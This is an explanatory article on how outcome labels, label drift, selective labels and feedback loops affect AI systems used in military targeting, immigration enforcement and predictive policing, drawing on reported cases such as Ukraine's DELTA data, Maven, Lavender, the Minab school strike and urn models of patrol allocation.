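The best-described collection is Avengers, a set of 5 million video frames in which people have marked and named the objects. It covers tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft such as the Shahed attack drone. RBC-Ukraine's *Украинская "оборонка" получила 5 млн фото для тренировки ИИ*, citing the Defence Ministry's press service, reports that most of the material comes from DELTA and that the collection keeps growing. Developers trained DELTA's target detection system on it. That system analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, the ministry says, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time.

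Other developers use the collection through Avengers Labs, a platform built by the team behind DELTA. The ministry has opened it to Ukrainian companies and vetted companies from partner countries. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* lists two main uses for models trained there. A drone can correct its own course after an operator has marked a target, or it can search for targets by itself within a set area. Up to 12 British companies may train models on the platform without removing the data, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*.

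Developers also get footage in other ways. Hubina, in *Over half a million hours of drone footage*, mentions the Brave1 Dataroom, where 100 Ukrainian companies train models on combat data. She also reports that Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, offers labelled drone video from Ukraine but does not disclose its source.

Censor.NET relays a statement by Fedorov that the ePoints scheme produces a dataset of verified combat data within DELTA, with a video for each strike, and that these data are used to train AI models. This is good evidence that developers train on footage from the scheme, but Fedorov does not say that "hit" and "destroyed" are the labels.

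There is some reason to doubt that they are. Training a detection model requires labels that show where in a frame the tank is, and a verdict on the whole strike does not provide that. In a statement quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Fedorov described the training material for DELTA's detection networks as millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Ukraine recorded about 820,000 struck targets in 2025 alone. Even if some drones hit several targets in one flight, the annotated frames can cover only a small part of the strikes, and some probably come from flights that struck nothing.

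Teams could still use the ePoints verdicts less directly, to decide which clips are worth annotating or to train a separate model that assesses damage. Developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press would have a motive for such shortcuts. One of them, who builds drones for the National Guard under the name Walrus, said that the shortage is of properly labelled and cleaned data, and that labelling is among the most expensive parts of the work. A verdict that an analyst in Kyiv has already given costs nothing extra. The retraining of Ukrainian models on new combat footage is documented, but no public account describes either of these uses of the verdicts, so their use as labels is a guess.

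### Independent checkers and interested units

An ePoints record is much stronger evidence that a strike worked than a pilot's word. The analyst in Kyiv works for a different organisation and does not fly the drones bought with the points. A second camera shows what happened after the first stopped transmitting. The points also give units a reason to film carefully and upload promptly. Few armies have got such careful, prompt records by ordering tired soldiers to fill in forms.

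The same reward gives them no reason to submit footage of a drone that loses its signal, hits a decoy or strikes an empty trench, because these outcomes earn nothing. DELTA takes in live drone feeds, so it may hold footage of many failures, but nobody has to pick it out and label it. Checking submitted clips more strictly would remove false claims but wouldn't add the missing failures. A data team that wanted examples of things that look like tanks but aren't would have to look beyond the submitted clips.

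A unit that realised too late that its target was a civilian car would have even less reason to upload the video. The Kyiv analysts might notice such a car if they saw it, but they judge from aerial pictures, and it is easier to tell from a picture of a body in a field that someone died than to tell who it was. The Washington Post could not independently verify the brigade's videos.

Points also influence what units do, which changes the data before anyone checks them. A soldier who gave his name as Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attack already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Verifiers can accurately record a strike on such a vehicle as a hit, but a training set might then include the same tank several times and treat a wreck as a worthwhile target. The BBC did not report how common this is.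 Other soldiers it heard from liked the scheme, and one complaint is weak evidence about a force that records thousands of strikes a day.

Changes in point values can also alter which targets units look for. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Fedorov told the BBC. When a soldier was worth 2 points and a tank 40, a unit needed 20 soldiers to match one tank. If the tank's value stayed the same and a soldier's rose to 12, the unit would need between three and four. Monthly counts of dead and wounded soldiers may therefore rise because units look for soldiers more often, and clips of infantry will then make up more of the archive. A model trained on how often each type of target appears in the archive would partly learn the point values.

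Even a verified category can be broad. Officials count killed and seriously wounded soldiers together. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told The Washington Post that it is unclear whether some of the wounded eventually return to fight.

### Who decides that a strike was an error

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound in north-western Syria where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Two friends were driving Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, home from an olive press through the nearby village of Barisha when American aircraft fired on their van. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right hand and later much of the arm.

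Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack.

If that account is right, the software worked as designed, since there was a vehicle, and the strike did what the commander intended. The Pentagon and the survivor contradict each other about who was in the van.

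The Pentagon's reviewers, who did not contact Barakat, concluded in 2020 that the men were enemy combatants who had shown hostile intent by ignoring warning shots. The broadcaster NPR sued for the documents and examined them in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). The warning shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van on an unlit road, which would have given the driver two or three seconds to react even at 15 miles an hour. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which suggested weapons on board, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended adding any intelligence on the men's status, but Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, later found no record that anyone had done so.

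They did, however, count missing evidence against him. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars' staff, reports that the claim was rejected partly because photographs of the van lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where a picture was taken. Social media companies routinely strip this out. Airwars reviewed 93 earlier military requests for information and found that the military had not asked for metadata in any of them.

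Ryan Goodman, a former legal adviser to the Defense Department, told NPR that the review focused on whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew and, in his view, did not properly assess whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants. Such a finding addresses whether the strike was justified but leaves open who the men were, so a data team that read it as "target confirmed" would be adding a fact nobody had established.

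NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) reports that Central Command opened a second review to make a "final determination" of the men's civilian status. Shabibi reports that the Pentagon never released the results. No public source reports that anyone used the Barisha strike, under either description, to retrain Maven. The dispute would make no difference to a model that only detects vehicles, because both sides agree that there was a van. But it would decide the label for a model that predicted hostility, and the military that carried out the strike was the first to rule on it.

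Even an error the military admits may never become a training label. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Central Command's chief technology officer had said publicly that computer vision helped to find targets for that night's strikes. When Airwars asked about this strike for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the officer had described. A data team can label such an error only if it can match the strike to the recommendation behind it. If the spokesperson was right, nobody could do that here. Airwars adds that none of the hundreds of American harm assessments it has read examined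 the targeting technology.

Airwars has also compared large numbers of strikes, using its own records of civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, so most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes.

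Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version published by The Intercept, argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they cannot show that Maven caused the rise in civilian deaths, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly beforehand and let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

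More than half of the software's early detections were wrong, according to a Lawfare review of Manson's book. But detection errors and civilian deaths don't necessarily rise and fall together. Wrong detections do little harm if operators discard them, and civilian deaths can increase after a military adopts an accurate detector if it lets the military strike more often.

### An address with a confidence score

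Outcomes in immigration enforcement are less final and often harder to interpret. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, a tool built by the software company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports that the tool maps people ICE might deport, brings up a dossier on each, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses the map to find places where many such people may live. The score draws on data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

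A visit to the address doesn't always show whether the score was right. If nobody answers the door, the person may have moved or may be at work. The visit can lead to an arrest even if the target doesn't live there, because officers may arrest a cousin who happens to be in. They might also find the right person at the right address but have no lawful reason for an arrest. ICE agents have testified that the app shows how many people in a place have an "immigration nexus". In *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Feng and Stanley (2026) note that this group includes naturalised citizens.

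The Department of Homeland Security says in its AI inventory entry for ELITE, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, that the AI only extracts addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants, and that officers review the resulting leads before they act. The language models are commercial products, and the department says that nobody used ICE data to design, develop or train them. Feng and Stanley argue that the entry significantly understates what the tool does.

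The entry's statement about training rules out a loop in which visits retrain the language models, but the entry doesn't mention the confidence score, so how the score is calculated remains unclear. The results of visits could affect the score without any retraining. For example, if an officer corrected an address in an ICE database that ELITE reads, the score might change the next time the software calculated it. No published document shows that the results of visits affect the score, in this way or any other.

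### The cases nobody examined

Because outcome labels are selective, ICE officers can learn something about the addresses they visit and nothing about those they leave alone.

Let x be the recorded facts of a case, y the true answer (1 for a fraudulent claim, 0 for an honest one) and d the decision to examine it (1 if examined, 0 if not). The database records y only when d = 1. A model trained on the records that include y estimates P(y = 1 | x, d = 1), the chance of fraud among examined cases with those facts. The organisation wants P(y = 1 | x), the chance among all cases with those facts.

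Among cases with the same recorded facts, the rate of true positives in the examined cases equals the rate in all cases if the decision to examine is unrelated to the true answer. That fails when operators respond to something that is not in the database. Suppose 10% of drivers with a certain record carry drugs, but police search only the nervous ones, of whom 30% do. An estimate based on the search records will put the chance at 30% for every driver with that record. The data are misleading because the officers were right to treat nervousness as a sign of carrying drugs, but the database has no field for it.

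It also doesn't help when nobody examines a certain kind of case. If every claim from pensioners scores below the threshold, the records contain no outcomes for pensioners, and P(y = 1 | x, d = 1) is undefined for them. The model will still score their claims by extrapolating from everyone else's.

Blanks also make it hard to tell how many true cases the model misses. Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases. The model flags 1,000, and investigators examine them and confirm 300, so precision is 30%. If 2% of the other 9,000 are true cases, the model has missed 180. It has then found 300 of 480 true cases, so recall is 62.5%.

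No outcome record contains the 2%. With a different share, the same records would go with a very different model:

| True cases among the 9,000 unflagged | Number missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 87% |
| 2% | 180 | 62.5% |
| 5% | 450 | 40% |
| 10% | 900 | 25% |

In every row the agency sees 1,000 investigations and 300 confirmed cases. A manager might call the programme a success in all four. The calculation also rests on an assumption favourable to the investigators, that they confirmed every true case among the 1,000 and no false ones.

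Besides making a random check, the agency might learn from differences between its investigators. If cases reach them by chance and some investigators examine many more than others, the extra cases they confirm give an idea of what their colleagues leave undiscovered.

Before retraining the model, the data team must decide how to treat the blanks. If it fills them with "no fraud", 180 true cases become examples of honest claims, and the next model will tend to score similar claims lower. If it leaves them out, the next model trains only on the 1,000 cases that the previous model flagged as suspicious, so it has little data on ordinary claims. Leaving them out usually misrepresents the data less, but the resulting scores may be badly wrong for most of the people the agency deals with.

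The Ukrainian ministry claims that its system finds 70% of enemy targets. This is a measure of recall, so calculating it requires a count of the targets that the system missed. The ministry's published description does not include the method. Presumably people marked every target they could find in a sample of video and compared their marks with the system's. If so, a gun hidden from both would be left out of the calculation. One of the Kyiv analysts told the BBC that artillery is the hardest part of the job because the Russians are so good at hiding it.

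## Label drift: when a category changes and its name does not

Label drift is a change in what people apply a category to while its name stays the same. Software seldom detects this, because the database still holds the same word in the same column. When an organisation retrains a model, it usually adds new labels to old ones, which works only if everyone who recorded a label meant the same thing by the category.

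Drift can begin with a reasonable decision. At the port in the earlier examples, "contraband" might at first mean drugs and weapons. Then a new manager asks the search teams to use it for undeclared televisions as well. Nobody edits the old records, so the training data now contain two categories under one name.

### Four changes that resemble drift

Several other changes can affect the port's figures in similar ways. In the table, x still stands for the recorded facts and y for the true answer, which here is whether a container holds drugs or weapons.

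| Change | Example at the port | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Label drift | Search teams start recording undeclared televisions as "contraband" | Which containers get the label |
| How common the category is | Smuggling increases on every route, and the share of containers with drugs rises from 1% to 2% | P(y) |
| Input data | A new shipping line brings in more furniture, which is as likely to hide drugs as it ever was | P(x) |
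| The relation being predicted | Smugglers switch from tile shipments to furniture shipments | P(y \| x) |
| Score threshold | The port starts flagging containers above 0.5 instead of 0.7 | How many containers the model flags |

Label drift is most easily confused with concept drift, a real change in the relation between a shipment's features and its contents that makes models go out of date. Electronics shipments will look riskier in the records if televisions start to count as contraband, but also if smugglers start hiding drugs among the televisions. Retraining is the right response to the change in smuggling, but after label drift it trains the model to flag televisions. The port can't tell from the labels alone which change has happened. Someone has to check what was in the containers or ask the search teams what they mean by "contraband".

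Changing a definition isn't necessarily a mistake. A customs service may well want to catch undeclared televisions, but it should then relabel the old cases to match the new definition or leave them out of the training data. Incentives can also change without any label drift. Ukraine's changing point values affect which targets units look for, but not what counts as a tank.

### The meaning of "Hamas operative"

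The best-known reported example concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military allegedly used to select people for bombing in Gaza. The main source is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published with its sister outlet Local Call. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

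By their account, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its developers supplied data on known operatives, and the system looks for people with similar features. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes such a machine without naming Lavender and gives examples of suspicious features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

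The ratings therefore depend on whom the developers counted as an operative. One source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The system also received data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He objected that a model trained on civil defence workers' phone records will give higher ratings to other civilians whose phones show similar patterns.

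The working definition also seems to have changed during the war. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that at times the army defined an operative more broadly, and the system then produced police officers and civil defence workers as targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. The army had already widened a related term, "human target", which used to mean a senior operative whom it could kill at home even with civilians present. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the term to everyone in Hamas' military wing, whatever their rank. That was an explicit decision, but lists from before and after it would cover very different people under the same heading.

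B. also said that superiors shouted at officers to produce more targets, and that on days when nobody had a high enough rating, the officers attacked people with lower ratings. He said the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", which could refer to the definition or to the threshold. Lowering the threshold doesn't change the definition, but it can compound the effect of a loose one. If the training data had already raised the ratings of civil defence workers, many of them might be just below the old threshold and among the first to become targets when it was lowered.

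The article does not establish whether anyone updated the training labels each time the working definition changed. If nobody did, officers were at times using a model trained on one definition to find people who met another. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, warns in an analysis that a trained system's output will be systematically flawed when categories are too broad or ambiguous.

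### What the 90% figure measured

According to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected about two weeks into the war, and judged the system 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. B., one of the sources, said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, confirming that the person was a man.

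The sample was probably large enough. With 300 people, chance alone would move the result by only about three percentage points either way. The checkers' standard is a more serious problem. They presumably applied the definition in force at the time, and if it covered civil defence workers, they counted a civil defence worker as a correct answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the checkers approved 270 people out of 300, and that 60 of the 270 were police officers or rescue workers. The model is 90% accurate under the broad definition but only 70% accurate (210 out of 300) under a definition limited to fighters, although the model and the sample are the same.

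The article uses the figure in two senses. In one passage the 90% refers to affiliation with Hamas, while in another the remaining 10% are people who did not belong to its military wing. A police officer employed by a Hamas-run ministry could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to the military wing. If the checkers tested for affiliation, more than 10% of the people selected may not have been fighters.

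The check therefore measured precision, meaning how often the model's selections agreed with the definition in use. It could not measure recall, because Lavender had selected every person in the sample. The result also applied only to the threshold at the time, so the army would have needed a new sample each time officers lowered it.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement to The Guardian, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described the system as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to give up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It said the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international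 law and further restrictions in the IDF's directives.

In its statement, the IDF said that a lawful target under international law is a member of an organised armed group or a person who directly participates in hostilities, and that its legal policy on this did not change during the war.

If the IDF's description is complete, there was no trained model and so no training label that could drift. The strongest evidence against this is a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, of which +972 Magazine obtained footage. The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that learned from lists of known militants and ranked other people by their resemblance to them. He said the military had used it in May 2021. The lecture is good evidence that such a tool existed, but it does not show how officers used Lavender two years later. (The lecturer also emphasised that people make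 the final decisions.)

Both accounts of the definition could be partly true, because a military's legal policy can stay the same while a data team adopts a looser working definition for its training set. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two sides, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The claims about training data and shifting definitions still rest on testimony from anonymous officers, so the caution about unverifiable claims in Sylvia's RUSI commentary applies to them too.

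### How people widen a rare category

Definitions can also drift without any decision from above. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested whether people widen a category when examples of it become rarer, using seven experiments and data from 342 Harvard students.

In the first experiment, 21 students each saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second, and said whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For one group, 50% of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% and stayed there from the 351st dot onwards. By the end, students in this second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots showed no shift.

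The effect appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and even when their share fell abruptly instead of gradually. In another version, the researchers asked some students to be consistent and offered others $10 each for being among the five most consistent. The shift was smaller in the group offered money but did not disappear. When blue dots became more common, the students' category of blue narrowed.

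One experiment came closer to a targeting task. Forty-eight students judged, over 800 views of computer-generated faces, whether the person shown was a threat. Earlier raters had scored the faces for how threatening they looked. When the share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6%, the students began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In the last experiment, 84 students reviewed proposals for scientific studies. As unethical proposals became rarer, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

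An analyst looking for armed men may face similar conditions after most fighters have left an area. If she starts to accept doubtful figures she would once have rejected, her category of "armed person" will widen while its written definition stays the same. But the direction of the shift depends on whether people find out when they are wrong. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online and analysed results from 51 people, who each did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people who were getting no feedback widened the category, as the students had. With feedback, they narrowed it and missed more blue dots.

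The narrowing agrees with a large body of research on visual search. In a simulated baggage check that Lyu and colleagues cite, people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags with weapons fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu and colleagues propose that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "no" more often and compensate by saying "yes" to doubtful cases, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious.

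An analyst who never learns what was in the picture might widen a category as targets become rare, while a port inspector who sees each container opened might narrow it. This is an extrapolation from untrained people who judged dots and shapes and got immediate feedback. Neither paper tested analysts or inspectors at work. Still, the results suggest that an organisation should not assume its operators will all drift in the same direction.

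### The school in Minab

An accurate label can also become stale if the person, place or object it describes changes and nobody updates the label. In label drift, by contrast, the televisions stay the same but the meaning of "contraband" changes.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Accounts of the death toll differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* also gives Amnesty International's figure of 156 people, including 120 children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*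 cites a Bloomberg investigation that put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The school building had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, a summary of Bloomberg's findings, reports that images from 2018 showed a football field and markings for children's activities. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that entry.

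The targeting software carried warnings that some records were out of date. CNN's sources, as summarised by Aydogan, said that senior commanders set the warnings aside to move quickly at the start of the war. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first, so fixed sites like this one came last. That order makes some sense because missile launchers move more often than buildings, but it means old labels stay longest on the sites where people have least reason to doubt them.

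Early speculation blamed AI for the strike on the school. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed human analysts, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and publicly available information about the school, or had failed to add this information to the database. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that excessive reliance on AI had contributed, because some staff at Central Command expected the Maven system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Zee News notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself.

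These accounts are compatible. The wrong label came from human records, and misplaced confidence in the software may have removed one chance to catch it. The Pentagon has not released its report, so all of this relies on what unnamed officials have said.

No source reports that anyone trained a model on the Minab entry. But databases of known sites are an obvious place to get labels for satellite images. A data team that matched this entry to a recent photograph would have trained its model on a school with a football field, labelled as a military facility.

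### From 5% to 9%

Retraining can make a slightly loose category looser. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 people whom analysts labelled "operative", and 50 of them, or 5 per cent, do not meet the team's original definition.

The team trains a model on these cases and uses it to find more. Operators accept 4,000 of its recommendations, and 10% of those, or 400 people, are misfits. The team adds the accepted cases to the original ones and labels them all "operative". The new set has 5,000 people and 450 misfits:

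(1,000 × 5% + 4,000 × 10%) ÷ 5,000 = 9%

The result is close to 10% because the accepted cases outnumber the originals four to one. Most of the next model's training examples of operatives will therefore be people the first model selected.

The effect of a 9% error rate depends on who is mislabelled. If all of them are rescue workers, the errors consistently raise the model's scores for rescue workers. If the training data also include 450 rescue workers correctly labelled "not operative", then 50 of the 500 rescue workers in the first set are labelled operatives (10%), compared with 450 of 900 in the second (50%). Training on the second set would pull the score for a typical rescue worker from about 0.1 towards 0.5.

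No report shows that anyone retrained Lavender on its own output. +972 Magazine's sources say that data on known operatives went into the system, but they don't say what happened to officers' approvals afterwards. If the army had used those approvals as training labels, a 20-second check of a target's sex would have removed almost none of the men who did not belong in the category.

### Detecting drift

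The easiest precaution is to date the definition. The team writes down what the category includes and excludes, with a few borderline examples, and gives each version a number and a date. The software then stores that number with every label. A data team that finds "operative, version 3, includes police" in a record can decide whether to combine those labels with ones from version 2. But this records only the changes that someone noticed and wrote down. The students in Levari and colleagues' study changed what they counted as part of a category even though their instructions stayed the same.

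Fixed reference cases can reveal such unnoticed shifts. The team sets aside a few hundred cases and mixes them into operators' ordinary work every few months, without showing the earlier answers. The pictures are identical each time, so a consistent change in the answers points to a change in the people. Levari and colleagues relied on the same principle when they compared early and late judgements of dots whose exact colours they knew. The answers changed mainly for colours in the middle of the range. A reference set therefore needs plenty of doubtful cases, because one with only obvious tanks and tractors would probably miss the drift.

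The team also needs a way to compare the answers over time, because operators whose standards drift together will still agree with each other on any single day. When Levari and colleagues had online raters score the research proposals in advance, all the raters saw the same 15 proposals, and their consistency was high (Cronbach's alpha was 0.85). Alpha would have stayed the same if every rater had become one point stricter.

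Comparing an operator's answers with her own earlier ones avoids this problem, though the usual statistic can still mislead. Say she labels 200 reference cases in January, 80 of them "operative". In July she changes 20 cases from "not operative" to "operative" and 2 in the other direction, so 178 answers, or 89%, stay the same. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

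κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The operator gave the same answer in January and July for 89% of cases. She chose "operative" for 40% of cases in January and 49% in July, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.51, or about 0.50. Her kappa is therefore 0.78, which many researchers would consider good. A careless colleague with the same January answers who changes 11 cases in each direction also gives the same answer 89% of the time, and her kappa is 0.77, slightly lower than that of the operator whose category has widened.

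The direction of the changes distinguishes them. If each of the first operator's 22 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split of 20 to 2 or more uneven would occur about once in 8,000 times. The team should therefore count changes in each direction, both overall and for groups such as police officers or rescue workers, where a widening category is likely to show first.

Reference cases cannot reveal stale labels, because their pictures never change. An operator shown the 2013 image of Minab would be right to call it a military compound every time. Someone has to compare the label with a new picture, which means recording when each label was last checked and setting a date for the next check.

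## How a model comes to confirm itself

Self-confirmation occurs when a model's outputs shape the data that an organisation later uses to train or test it, so that its earlier judgements appear correct. This can happen even in an organisation that has solved every problem described so far, where operators read each recommendation, forms record what they think, and everyone means the same thing by each category. Nearly all the new records would still come from places or people that the model had picked out, so the model could go wrong even if every record were accurate.

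Researchers have worked out most of the theory for models that forecast where crimes will occur, partly because American cities publish their crime records.

### Four premises

The argument that such a model confirms itself has four premises: the model directs officers to certain areas, officers record the offences they find where they patrol, the police department trains the next model on those records, and nobody corrects for how much officers patrolled each area. If all four hold, an area with many past records gets more patrols, the patrols add more records, and the next model scores the area higher still.

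The first premise is false if officers mostly go where emergency calls send them. The records may still be biased, but the model contributes little to that bias.

The second can fail because patrols find almost nothing. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a trial in Pittsburgh in which police made four arrests in 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots. It can also fail because patrols deter crime, as they are meant to. The Pittsburgh trial reported a 34% fall in serious violent crime in short-lived hot spots, although a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction. When patrols do deter crime, fewer crimes are recorded in the areas officers visit, and a retrained model sends officers elsewhere.

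If the department never retrains the model, the third premise fails, and any bias in the original model persists without growing. The records can still mislead a manager who uses them to test the model. If 80% of patrols go to flagged areas, about 80% of discoveries will come from those areas, even if the department chose them at random.

The fourth premise fails if the data team divides each area's discoveries by the number of patrols it received, because extra patrols then no longer look like extra crime. But an area that nobody patrolled has no discoveries to divide, which is the selective labels problem again.

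### Two areas and one officer

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to its simplest form, with one officer and two areas, A and B. Mathematicians call this an urn model, because the department's records behave like coloured balls in an urn, red for A and black for B. Each day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. With 30 red balls and 20 black ones, the chance of going to A is 60%.
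2. The officer discovers a crime with a fixed probability, the discovery rate of that area.
3. If there was a discovery, the department adds one ball of that area's colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The mix of colours represents the department's estimate of where crime happens. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match crime, so that an area with 55% of the crime gets 55% of the patrols. They also assume, generously, that the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both areas.

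If the two rates are equal, the correct split is half and half, but the urn does not tend towards it. A few chance discoveries in A in the first weeks bring more patrols to A, and those patrols make more discoveries there, which preserves the early lead. The split varies at first, then settles at a level set by early chance. When the urn starts with 10 balls of each colour, the lasting split is more uneven than 60 to 40 in over a third of runs. A department that ended up with 65% of its patrols in A would also make 65% of its discoveries there, so it would find no reason in its records to doubt the split.

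If the rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets nearly every patrol. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10% and 11%, and the second area's share of patrols tends to 100%.

It helps to follow the average path. Let the discovery rates be 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, and let a and b be the two counts of balls. One patrol adds 0.6 × a/(a + b) to A's count on average and 0.5 × b/(a + b) to B's. In percentage terms, A's count therefore always grows 1.2 times as fast as B's, whatever the current split. From 10 balls each, this gives

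b = 10 × (a/10)^(5/6)

| A's count | B's count | Patrols so far | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 25 | 63 | 55% |
| 100 | 68 | 266 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 464 | 2,560 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 3,160 | 22,950 | 76% |

The proportional share for A is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 55%. The average path reaches that share after about 63 patrols and then continues past it, because nothing in the urn makes it stop there.

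This is very slow. At one patrol a day, A would need 63 years to reach 76%, and about 10 million patrols to reach 90%. The change slows because each new ball alters a large collection less than a small one. Patrols shift much faster if the model ignores old records. Suppose the department has enough patrols for chance to even out, and each month it divides them according to the previous month's discoveries alone. The odds of a patrol going to A then multiply by 1.2 every month, and A has 90% of the patrols within a year. Training on recent data is the normal remedy for concept drift, so a department that uses it may also speed up the feedback between patrols and discoveries.

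### Throwing away discoveries to learn the rates

The urn model goes wrong because it counts discoveries without regard to how many patrols produced them. To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose that the department keep the record of each discovery for training with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols.

If p is A's share of patrols, the chance that the next patrol adds a ball for A is now p × 0.6 × (1 − p), the product of the chances that the officer goes to A, that the officer discovers a crime there, and that the department keeps the record. The chance that it adds a ball for B is (1 − p) × 0.5 × p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so A and B gain balls in the ratio 0.6 to 0.5, whatever the value of p. As the new balls come to outnumber the original ones, A's share of the urn settles at 55%, wherever it started.

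The department can do this without opening up the software, because the method only filters what goes in. But at a split of 76 to 24, the department would leave out about two-thirds of its discoveries. It could instead keep them all and weight each one by the inverse of its area's share of patrols, as survey statisticians do with groups they have sampled unequally. With 99% of patrols in A, however, one discovery in B would count about 100 times, and the estimate would vary widely. Neither method works if no patrols go to B, which could happen in practice because officers using PredPol go to the areas with the highest predictions rather than choosing by drawing balls.

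The correction also recovers only the rate of discovery per patrol. If officers in A stop and search people more readily than officers in B, A's rate will be higher for the same amount of crime, and the corrected urn will reproduce that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail once discoveries no longer track crime.

They tested it on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They put the rate at 3.69 incidents a day in the area with the most past incidents and 2.82 in the second area, so the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. They gave each ball a 1% chance of vanishing each day, to imitate a model with a limited memory, and ran the urn 1,000 times. Without the correction, the first area ended up with all the patrols. With it, the area's share settled near 56.7%.

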